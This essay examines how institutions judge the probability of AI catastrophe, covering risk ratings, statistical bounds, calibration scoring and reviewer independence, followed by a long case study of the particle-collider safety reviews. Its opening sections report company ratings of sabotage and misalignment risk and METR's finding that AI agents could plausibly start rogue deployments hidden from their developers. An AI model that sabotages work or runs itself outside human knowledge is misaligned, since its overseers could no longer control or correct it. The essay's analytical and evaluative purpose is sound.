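# How institutions can make credible and well-calibrated assessments of AI catastrophe

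## What these assessments are and how to judge them

An institutional assessment of AI catastrophe is a published judgement of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause harm on the largest scale, made by a body with authority over, or responsibility for, that risk. "Catastrophe" has no agreed meaning. The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Some laws define it by specific thresholds, and some forecasters ask only about human extinction. AI has not yet caused harm on that scale, so nobody can check these judgements against past cases.

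AI companies publish risk reports in which they argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose. In its summary, Anthropic rates four dangers, including sabotage by its own models and help with novel biological weapons, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", without putting a number on any of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used neither numbers nor ratings when it examined AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust.

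Governments contribute too. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the AI scenarios published by the British science and technology department range from gradual adoption to global catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) brings together the scientific evidence, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

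Forecasters express their assessments as percentages. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. According to Longterm Wiki, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on earlier questions) and 3% among subject experts. The institute also launched a long-running panel of AI experts in November 2025.

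### Words or numbers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies choose how to express a risk estimate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company may give a score such as "moderate", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, a probability distribution, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

Verbal ratings of risk are the easiest kind of assessment to write but the hardest to use. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk in the summary of a model's documentation from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that in August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that models act on aims their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Readers cannot tell whether that increase meant the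 risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

There is some evidence that forecasts are more accurate when expressed as numbers than as words or on coarse scales. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who studied forecasts of geopolitical events, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that verbal phrases and coarse scales reduce accuracy, most of all for the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman added that precise numbers helped especially with very rare events such as mass atrocities. However, forecasts of those events can be scored against outcomes, while Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI. They also warn that a single figure can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Publishing a range with the reasons for it seems the best answer to both worries, since readers can see how wide the range is and why.

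### Estimates, bounds and expected deaths

A risk estimate gives the probability of an event, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident at a plant within ten years. A risk bound gives a maximum for that probability. A bound of 1 in 1,000 is correct whether the actual chance is 1 in 1,001 or 1 in a billion.

Safety standards treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. One simple way to combine them is to multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If one in a million is only an upper bound on the probability, 8,000 is also an upper bound, and the expected number could be close to zero.

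Without a record of past accidents, assessors can estimate probabilities through expert elicitation or probabilistic risk assessment. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. Probabilistic risk assessment is an engineering method of dividing an accident into steps, giving each a probability and combining the probabilities. For example, if a theft requires a break-in (1 in 10) and then an alarm failure (1 in 100), the chance of the theft is 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that a break-in doesn't make the alarm more likely to fail, as it would if the burglar might cut the alarm cable.

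### What a clean record proves

The absence of accidents is evidence as well, and statisticians have a simple rule for how much. Suppose every trial carries the same unknown chance *p* of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

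(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A hundred operations without complications are compatible with a complication rate as high as 3%, and a thousand with a rate as high as 0.3%.

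The rule assumes that someone would have noticed an accident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore has them ask, before calculating anything, how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers studied for how long. AI adds a difficulty because developers keep replacing their models, and a record without accidents applies only to the model that was in use at the time.

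The rule applies to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use that had passed with no major incident. On their own, such weeks can be very weak evidence. At an accident rate of 3/*n*, the chance of at least one accident in the next *n* trials is 95%. So six weeks without an accident cannot rule out, at the usual level of confidence, a 95% chance that the model will cause one in the next six. Counting conversations instead of days does not help, because the next six weeks will include millions of conversations too. Almost all the support for "very low" has to come from the argument about the model itself, and METR thought several parts of that argument were weak without more analysis and experiments.

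Using the bound as an estimate, which people often do out of caution, is also risky. Suppose one machine has run 100 times without failing and another has run 10,000 times without failing. Their upper bounds are 3% and 0.03%. A manager who divides the safety budget in proportion to these bounds will spend nearly all of it on the machine with the shorter history, even if the engineers all know it is the sturdier design. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues more generally that bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire in later calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative", using all the available information and showing the full uncertainty.

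### Why calibration is hard to check

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe an old dispute about whether a unique event can have a probability at all. Many people doubt that it can, while others reply that every event is unique in some way and that the answer depends on which class of events one places it in.

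Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The main alternative is the logarithmic score. In the form used here, it is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here is how two forecasters fare if they disagree by a factor of a thousand:

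| Forecast | Brier score, no event | Brier score, event | Log penalty, no event | Log penalty, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |

As long as the event does not happen, their Brier scores differ by about one part in a million. The logarithmic score separates them clearly only after the event happens, which is too late to be useful for a global catastrophe.

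Repeated events allow a fairer test, but it can take more than 10,000 of them, and no institution will ever make that many comparable judgements about AI catastrophe. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) calculated how often 10,000 trials would be enough to tell a forecast of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 3,000. With the Brier score, the result was inconclusive 79% of the time when the higher forecast was correct and 85% of the time when the lower one was. With the logarithmic score, the figures were 70% and 85%.

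The Brier score also barely penalizes forecasters for denying a small risk. *The problem with the Brier score*, by Jewson, shows that for an event with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, even though zero rules out something that does happen and 1 in 400 is a reasonable attempt. Serafini and colleagues show more generally that, for any event less likely than not, zero beats every forecast of more than twice the true probability. Forecasting the true probability still gets the best expected score, but for a 1 in 1,000 event its advantage over zero is only one millionth.

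Average scores hide skill on rare events for a similar reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half of them close to coin flips and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no skill on the rest gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another, with moderate skill on the coin flips but no insight into the rare events, gets about 0.1 and looks better, since lower scores are better. Measuring calibration alone doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster who always states the base rate will be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. The paper recommends computing at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score.

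Institutions can judge these assessments only by indirect evidence. A forecaster's record on questions about more common, nearer-term events can reveal carelessness or a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low, but it cannot show that the forecaster can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk.

### Whether the probability is low at all

Much of this arithmetic assumes that the probability of catastrophe is small, which is disputed for AI. Published figures run from far below 1% to above 10%. Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions, though a good part is plain disagreement. Forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from AI of any origin. Anthropic considers how much its own systems add to the risk from other developers, and separately how much risk there would be if the whole industry had similar models and practices.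 A company can rate the risk from its present models "very low" without contradicting a forecaster who gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100.

Which errors matter most depends on how large the risk is. If an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, the main worry is argument failure, meaning that the reasoning is unsound because a theory, model or calculation is wrong. Even a slight chance of such a flaw may be far larger than the stated risk. If the true risk is nearer 10%, ordinary forecasting errors have enormous consequences, because with 8 billion lives at stake, the difference between 10% and 20% is 800 million expected deaths.

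Whether the disagreement has practical consequences depends on how much a precaution costs relative to the loss it would prevent. A precaution that would prevent a loss entirely is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. Against a loss of 1,000 units, a safeguard that costs 1 unit is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, and both tournament medians are well above that. A safeguard that costs 20 units needs a probability above 2%, which the experts' median exceeds but the superforecasters' does not.

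An acceptable-risk threshold is the probability above which an activity should not go ahead. Ideally, it is set before anyone assesses the risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do, and often don't include a margin for error in the tests.

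### Four standards

The first question about an assessment is whether its evidence supports its conclusion. Tests of AI models often fall short here because they measure what a model can do, which, as Ziosi and colleagues stress, does not by itself express a risk. A conclusion can also be true but poorly supported. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its "very low" rating for that danger.

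The second standard is calibration, despite the limits on checking it. In practice, this requires an institution to publish its best estimate, without raising it to be cautious or lowering it to reassure, and to compare its estimates with outcomes when possible.

The third is independence, which means that the people reviewing an assessment do not gain from its conclusion and are free to publish their own. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits of AI systems in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block unfavorable findings. METR had more freedom in its study of the four companies, since none of them could block publication. But each could withdraw silently partway through and could ask for redactions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were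 neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment.

The last criterion is that people should trust an assessment more when it deserves trust and less when it does not. High public confidence does not meet this criterion if a careless report would have won just as much.

An assessment can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a company runs a new AI agent 3,000 times without an accident and reports a risk of at most 1 in 1,000 per run. A university panel, publicly funded and free to publish whatever it likes, recounts the runs and confirms the figure. The review is independent and the arithmetic is right, but all 3,000 runs took place in a sealed test environment, and customers will give the agent access to the internet and their bank accounts. The runs support that bound for the tests but not for the product, and the panel missed this because the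 company had asked it only to check the count. Readers who see "independently reviewed" on the cover and believe the figure are trusting the report more than its evidence justifies, even if the agent never causes any harm.

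## How physicists argued that particle colliders were safe

Particle physicists had to publish judgements of this kind long before AI companies did. In 1999 and again in 2008, a laboratory asked physicists to assess whether a machine it was preparing to start could destroy the Earth, as some people feared. The physicists had no past accidents to count, but they had evidence of a kind AI developers lack, because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Much of the argument was about how similar the natural collisions are to those in the machines.

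The first machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), it strips gold atoms of their electrons and sends the nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring so that they collide and recreate the extremely hot matter that existed just after the Big Bang. In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek about strangelets, hypothetical particles that the collisions might produce. Wilczek compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact, and newspapers were soon discussing doomsday. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine every proposed disaster. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999), concluded that evidence,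 theory or both "firmly excluded" all of them.

### The three feared accidents

The simplest fear was that a collision would create a black hole, which would then swallow the Earth. The collider's total energy was higher than any earlier accelerator's, but Busza and colleagues pointed out that a batter hitting a fastball involves far more. Whether a black hole forms depends on how tightly the energy is packed. They assumed that all of it ended up in the smallest space the collision allowed, and found that gravity would still be 10²² (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) times too weak to form a black hole.

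Vacuum decay would be the worst of the three. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states. Some have speculated that ours is not the most stable state, and that a violent enough collision could start a bubble of a more stable one, much as a knock can make water freeze when it has been cooled below its freezing point. The bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The committee had strong theoretical reasons to think the collider's energy was too low for this, but it did not think theory alone could give a firm limit. It relied instead on cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei that travel through space and occasionally collide. In 1983, two astrophysicists, Hut and Rees, had estimated how many such collisions have taken place in the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us by now. For gold nuclei at the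 Brookhaven energy, their formula gives about 10³⁵, compared with the roughly 2 × 10¹¹ collisions the collider would produce in ten years.

Strangelets were the hardest danger to dismiss. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. Such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei, in which case a strangelet could grow by converting them, depending on its electric charge. Nuclei are positive, so a positive strangelet would repel them, collect a cloud of electrons and remain in the wall of the collider as an unusual kind of atom. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, become positive, and then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb the next nucleus. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), the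 strangelet would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth once it reached about 0.3 billionths of a gram, and it might eventually turn the whole planet into a lump about 100 metres in radius.

For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to live long enough to start growing, gold collisions would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. Busza and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. For the third, they had estimates from two models of how nuclei form in lower-energy collisions. The estimates were for a strangelet about as heavy as 20 protons with a positive charge, which would be harmless and should be easier to make. One model predicted one such strangelet in 2 × 10²⁷ collisions, and the other predicted one in 10⁴³. The models disagree by a factor of about 10¹⁶, so their predictions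 should not be taken literally. But even at the higher rate, the chance of making one such strangelet in ten years would be about 1 in 10¹⁶, and the committee expected the new collider to be worse at making them than older machines.

### The Moon as a test

The committee considered these theoretical arguments sufficient but preferred not to rely on them alone. Cosmic rays also hit the Moon, which has no atmosphere to stop them and has plenty of iron in its surface. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon with at least the energy that Brookhaven's previous accelerator used. If any of them had produced a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would now be a small ball of strange matter. As with the surgeons' clean records, this limits the chance *p* that a single collision produces one, here to roughly 1 in 10²⁸, and the risk from the collider has an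 upper bound:

collisions in the collider ÷ harmless collisions on the Moon = (2 × 10¹¹) ÷ 10²⁸ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

The physicists used 1/*n* instead of the surgeons' 3/*n*, so at the usual 95% confidence all their lunar bounds should be three times higher.

Direct searches could never have come close to this. Experiments at the previous accelerator had looked for strangelets and found none, which implied that at most about one in a billion collisions produced one. At that rate, the new collider could still have made 200 strangelets in ten years.

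The lunar figure is a weak comparison because the new collider used gold instead of iron and had much more energy. Very heavy nuclei such as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and only about one cosmic ray in 500,000 has the equivalent of the collider's full energy. With both restrictions, the number of relevant collisions on the Moon falls from 10²⁸ to about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is still a million times more than in the collider. The comparison also had a problem with speed.

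### Fast strangelets and slow ones

The collider might make slow strangelets, a kind that never had a chance to do harm on the Moon. Its particles collide head-on at equal speeds, which could leave a strangelet almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, much of what it produces flies on at close to the speed of light, just as the wreck keeps moving when a lorry hits a parked car. Strangelets would be about as fragile as nuclei, so a fast one would probably break up in the lunar soil before it could stop and begin to grow.

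How much this matters depends on how fast strangelets would be moving when they left a collision. Busza and colleagues expected them to move at close to the speed of one of the two original nuclei. On the Moon, one of those nuclei is standing still, so a few strangelets would be slow enough to survive. To account for how few, Busza and colleagues divided the number of useful lunar collisions by a million, which raised the bound from 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Dar and colleagues made the worst-case assumption that strangelets appear only at rest relative to the colliding pair. In that case, every strangelet made on the Moon would break up while those made in the collider would all survive, so the Moon's survival would not be evidence that the collider is safe.

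To replace the Moon as evidence, they looked for a natural collision that leaves its products nearly at rest, and found it in deep space, where two cosmic rays of almost equal energy can meet head-on. Such collisions are very rare, but space is large enough for many to have happened. They calculated that over ten billion years these collisions would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* slow strangelets in every cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets on average when it formed. Any star that contained one would turn into strange matter and release more energy than a supernova.

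Astronomers can check for that. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars. If a fraction 10¹⁶ × *p* of them exploded in this way over ten billion years, there would be 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* explosions a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that at most half that many additional explosions of an unknown kind, or 0.0025 a year, could go unnoticed. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk from ten years of collisions below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. They also considered stars that burn up slowly instead of exploding. Those would make galaxies brighter than astronomers observe, and the most pessimistic version of that argument gives a bound of 1 in 500,000.

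They summarised their main result by writing that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, pointed out to them that this was a mistake. If *p* were exactly at their limit, the collider would take 500 million years, on average, to produce one dangerous strangelet. They had treated a limit on a small risk as a guarantee of safety until the risk became large.

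The supernova argument fails if strangelets are short-lived. A strangelet that lived for, say, a second would have plenty of time to stop in the wall of a collider and start growing, but one made in space would decay millions of years before it could become part of a star. The Moon argument doesn't have this problem, because a slow strangelet there would be surrounded by matter immediately. So the supernova argument would rule out danger if strangelets were always slow relative to the colliding pair, and the Moon argument would if they were short-lived, but neither would if they were both.

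### Two versions of the Brookhaven bounds

Busza and colleagues calculated the lunar bound for four cases, which differ in which natural collisions are accepted as substitutes for the collider's. The first version of their report, from 1999, gave the results as safety margins rather than probabilities. If the collider were going to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, the Moon should already have produced five billion that survived, or 10,000, or 50,000, depending on the case. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, converted these margins into bounds on the chance of catastrophe and compared them with the bounds in the revised version, published in 2000.

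| Natural collisions that count | Bound for ten years, 1999 | Bound for ten years, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Iron on iron, new collider's energy | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Gold on iron, new collider's energy | none | none |

The tenfold improvement came from a small correction that the first version had left out. If strangelets tend to be fast, some of those made in the collider would break up too.

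The committee changed its wording more than its numbers. In 1999, it wrote that the second and third cases left "a comfortable margin of error". A margin of 10,000 strangelets could easily look comfortable, but it is much harder to describe a bound of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth that way. After criticism from Kent, the committee dropped the phrase and explicitly declined to decide what level of risk would be acceptable. It also acknowledged the problem of short-lived strangelets and conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

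The committee did not think this made the collider dangerous. It took the first case "very seriously", because its members expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies and thought iron was a reasonable stand-in for gold. With the same two assumptions, it improved the supernova bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻²¹. It regarded the assumptions that defeat the Moon argument as "bizarre" and those that defeat the supernova argument as highly contrived. (Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, objected that the lunar bounds would also fail if only collisions of gold with gold made strangelets, which needs no odd assumption about speed.)

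The word "bizarre" doesn't give a probability, and readers need one to use the range in the table. Suppose, as an illustration, that a reader gives the first case a 99.9% chance of being the right comparison and the last case 0.1%. The combined lunar bound is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the last case, and it would be about the same whether the first case's bound were 1 in 50 billion or zero. The lowest bound in the table is therefore of little use unless someone can say how unlikely the other cases are.

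### What survivors can infer

All these arguments infer safety from the survival of something. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that this can mislead when the observer could not have existed otherwise. People can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. If a cosmic accident wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few surviving civilisations would still look back on a perfect safety record. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, and so are the years that the Brookhaven collider has since run without harm.

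Most of the evidence about strangelets and black holes avoids this problem. If Mars had turned into strange matter, people on Earth could have survived to notice. Vacuum decay is different because the bubble would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another region before it reached them. Anyone alive to count the 10³⁵ collisions of gold nuclei would therefore find that all of them had been harmless, whether or not such collisions were safe.

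Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by using the date the Earth formed. Let τ be the average time between catastrophes in any one place. The chance that a place is still intact at time *t* after the Big Bang is then e^(−*t*/τ). Multiplying this by the rate at which habitable planets form at time *t* gives the distribution of formation dates that surviving observers should expect for their planets. If τ is short, nearly all of them should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be unlikely if catastrophes were frequent. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore ruled out any τ below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence, which put the rate of natural catastrophes at no more than about one in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven report, nature would trigger such events at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators,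 so they lowered the bound for accelerators to 1 in 10¹² a year.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), Kent disputed both steps of the new argument. He argued that the first step works only for catastrophes that also prevent planets from forming later, whereas an asteroid, for example, cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. He also argued that the most cautious reading of the Brookhaven argument supports a factor of 10, not 1,000. These objections seem right for strangelets, but they barely weaken the argument about vacuum decay, for which it was most needed. A region that had decayed would never form an Earth, and natural collisions of the relevant kind outnumber the collider's by far more than 1,000 to one.

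### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It mostly collides protons, at much higher energies than Brookhaven's machine, and collides lead nuclei for part of the year. CERN published a safety report in 2003 and asked five physicists to update it before the collider started. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) begins with another count of cosmic rays. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have hit it with energies equivalent to LHC collisions or higher, producing as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would. The equivalent figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe together.

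The difference in speed applied here too, but this time the main concern was black holes. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make them. But some theorists have proposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity becomes very strong at tiny distances. If so, a collision between two protons might create a black hole.

Such a black hole should disappear almost instantly. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes lose energy by radiation, and one this small would vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. No experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. A more general argument from quantum mechanics is that if two quarks can combine to make a black hole, the black hole can decay back into quarks.

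Even if all of this is wrong and the black holes are stable, most of them would inherit an electric charge from the quarks that made them. Charged objects lose energy quickly as they pass through matter, so even fast black holes made by cosmic rays would stop inside the Earth, or inside the Sun for black holes heavier than about 7,000 protons. The Earth and the Sun would have been collecting them for billions of years, with no visible effect.

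That leaves stable black holes with no charge, which would fly straight through both. It is difficult to construct a theory that allows them, because a black hole loses its charge through a quantum process very similar to the one that makes it radiate. If it cannot radiate, it probably cannot lose its charge either. The failure of one safeguard therefore makes the other more likely to hold, whereas engineers usually worry that safeguards can fail together.

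In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that stable, neutral black holes exist, and calculated how fast they would grow. At each uncertain step, they chose the assumption that most weakened the case for safety, using the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the dense stars they used as a test. They also assumed that some of the LHC's black holes would stay trapped in the Earth, although most would probably escape into space.

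How quickly a black hole could consume the Earth depends on how far the strong form of gravity reaches before the familiar weak form takes over. If it reaches less than about 20 nanometres, consuming the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it reaches further, the Earth could be in danger much sooner, but then white dwarfs should not exist. These are burnt-out stars with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Giddings and Mangano showed that black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars if strong gravity reached further than about 1.5 nanometres. Every possible distance is therefore covered by at least one of the two arguments, and distances between 1.5 and 20 nanometres are covered by both.

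How long the Earth or a white dwarf would last depends heavily on the number of dimensions of space and time. With six, the Earth might last only tens of thousands of years, but white dwarfs as heavy as the Sun would be gone in a few thousand. With seven, the Earth would last at least 6 billion years and a white dwarf at most about 80 million. Astronomers know of several heavy white dwarfs much older than that, including one about 2.5 billion years old whose magnetic field is weak enough to let in the necessary cosmic rays. With eight or more dimensions, the Earth would be safe for around 100 billion years.

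Neutron stars, which are denser still, provided another check. Their magnetic fields deflect most cosmic rays, so Giddings and Mangano considered neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. A cosmic ray that hit the ordinary star could produce a neutral black hole, which would then pass through the neutron star's magnetic field without being deflected. They presented this check as less certain than the one based on white dwarfs. It could fail if the most energetic cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei and if neutrinos, particles that should also produce black holes, were missing or unusually unreactive.

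### New data on strangelets

In 1999, Dar and colleagues warned that their supernova argument would be much weaker for the LHC. Cosmic rays with the energy of its lead collisions are so rare that the safety margin shrank by a factor of about 50,000. Applying that factor to their Brookhaven figure gives a bound of about 1 in 1,000 for ten years of running. They recommended improving the astronomical argument or relying more on what physicists know about collisions of heavy nuclei.

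By 2008, eight years of results from Brookhaven had made the second option much more attractive. They showed that the proportions of particles a collision produces depend almost entirely on the temperature (about 1.6 trillion degrees) and on how densely protons and neutrons are packed. Strangelets would be cold and fragile, so finding one in such a collision would be like finding an ice cube in a furnace. Protons and neutrons are spread more thinly at higher energies, which makes strangelets even less likely, so Ellis and colleagues concluded that the higher-energy LHC would be less likely to make them than the Brookhaven collider had been.

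The new data also supported two assumptions behind the older Moon argument. Brookhaven had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same furnace model described the results as well as it did for gold. The particles also had at least as wide a spread of speeds as Busza and colleagues had assumed for strangelets. Ellis and colleagues noted that the supernova argument still had a gap for short-lived strangelets.

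They also explained how to check their reasoning once the LHC was running. About 1,000 collisions of lead nuclei would be enough for a first test of the furnace model, and this would be one of the experiments' first analyses. Such a test cannot show that an estimate of a tiny probability was right, but it could have revealed early that the argument rested on a false premise.

### With and without a number

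Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat" and gave no probability of catastrophe. The closest they came was in an appendix, where they used the furnace model to calculate that the LHC's lead collisions had about a 1 in 10¹³ chance of creating even one ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons over the whole programme. A strangelet of that size should be rarer still.

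This is ten billion times lower than the bound of 1 in 1,000 that follows from the supernova argument, almost entirely because it relies more on theory. Dar and colleagues deliberately used as little theory as possible, so their bound was weak but would hold despite many kinds of theoretical error. The lower figure is only as reliable as the furnace model. That model had passed every test at Brookhaven, but those tests covered particles with at most three strange quarks, and Ellis and colleagues did not estimate the chance that it fails for particles with many more.

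The numbers in the Brookhaven report made it easier to criticise, which was mostly an advantage. Kent could compare "comfortable" with 1 in 10,000 and see that something was wrong, and readers can see from the four cases that the result depends on whether iron is a fair substitute for gold. But readers could also easily mistake the bounds for estimates. A bound of 1 in 100,000 on the end of the world is alarming, even if everyone who calculated it believes the true risk is many orders of magnitude lower. The committee came to regard its worst-case analysis as a trap, because it is always possible to add another pessimistic assumption.

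The CERN report avoided that problem, and its reasoning about black holes was also better. It relied on a calculation that covered unlikely cases as well as likely ones, so a reader who rejects Hawking's theory can still rely on the evidence from white dwarfs. It would be hard to justify a specific probability that Hawking was wrong. But without any probabilities, readers could not tell whether the Brookhaven data had made strangelets half as likely as people thought in 2003 or a millionth as likely, and nobody could compare the result with a limit on acceptable risk.

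## Who reviewed the colliders and how much risk they allowed

Neither laboratory had a limit on acceptable risk when it asked for a review. Each chose its own reviewers, who decided how much risk to allow.

Brookhaven's director picked the four physicists who wrote its report. The US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, helped fund the research of all four, as Busza and colleagues stated on their first page. The other early study of the Brookhaven collider, by Dar and colleagues, came from CERN's theory division. CERN had no direct stake in Brookhaven's machine, but it also planned to collide heavy nuclei and would face the same fears.

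The law professor Eric Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, described closer ties between CERN and its reviewers. One of the six members of the 2003 panel was a CERN physicist, though CERN called the panel independent. All five members of the 2008 panel worked in CERN's theory division, but the final version of their report lists one of them only under a Moscow institute. Another member, Michelangelo Mangano, was helping to judge his own paper, because he had co-written the study of white dwarfs on which the panel relied. His co-author, Steven Giddings, worked in California, but CERN had already approved him for a visiting post.

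The LHC had cost roughly $10 billion, and physicists remembered that the US Congress had cancelled an earlier giant collider. One senior CERN physicist said most member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place".

CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises its governing council, checked the work before the public saw it. The wording about black holes became stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The panel then wrote that black holes "present no conceivable danger", and the committee called the panel's work "proof" that the LHC was safe.

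The British Institute of Physics and the particle physics division of the American Physical Society endorsed the panel's report after it was published. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disagreed, using another model of black holes to argue that they might destroy the Earth but spare white dwarfs. He also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano replied to the first argument within 19 days, and the two physicists whose model Plaga had used later argued that the LHC was safe. In late 2009, Johnson wrote that CERN still had not answered the second argument.

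### The case for using insiders

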